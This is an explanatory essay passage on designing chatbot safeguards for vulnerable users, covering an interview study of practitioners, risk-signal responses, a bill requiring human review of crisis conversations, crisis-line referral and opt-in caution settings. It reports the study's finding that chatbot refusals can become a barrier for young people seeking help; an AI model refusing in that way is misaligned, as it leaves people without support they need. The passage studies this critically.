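A safeguard that applies to every user can still be badly designed. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. They read chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as abuse and eating disorders, and preferred replies that asked about the situation, explained the risks and pointed towards a trusted adult. Many safety tests count a refusal as a success, but Cha and colleagues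 warn that a refusal can be one more barrier for a young person who is already reluctant to seek help. The study used single messages and measured professional opinion, so it doesn't show which replies leave young people better off.

Xu and colleagues propose that the chatbot respond to signs of risk in the conversation, whoever the user is, and this is probably the best default for delusions. It can also protect people having their first episode, whom a search for diagnosed users would miss.

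More intrusive measures make sense only when the danger is clearer. Under a bill described in a California Assembly analysis, a conversation would pause after a credible expression of crisis until a human moderator had reviewed it. Over a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning, so spending even ten minutes on each would take about 5,000 full-time reviewers. The pause might also leave a person in crisis waiting without a reply. Immediately offering a direct line to a crisis service seems safer, and Adam's Law allows operators to do this instead of notifying a linked parent when a child is in imminent danger.

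Some users could choose extra protection. A man with bipolar disorder might ask the chatbot, while he is well, to be more cautious if he starts writing all night, and to stay cautious even if he later objects. This would respect his privacy more than secretly trying to detect his illness. It would not help a student who has never been ill and has no reason to turn the setting on.
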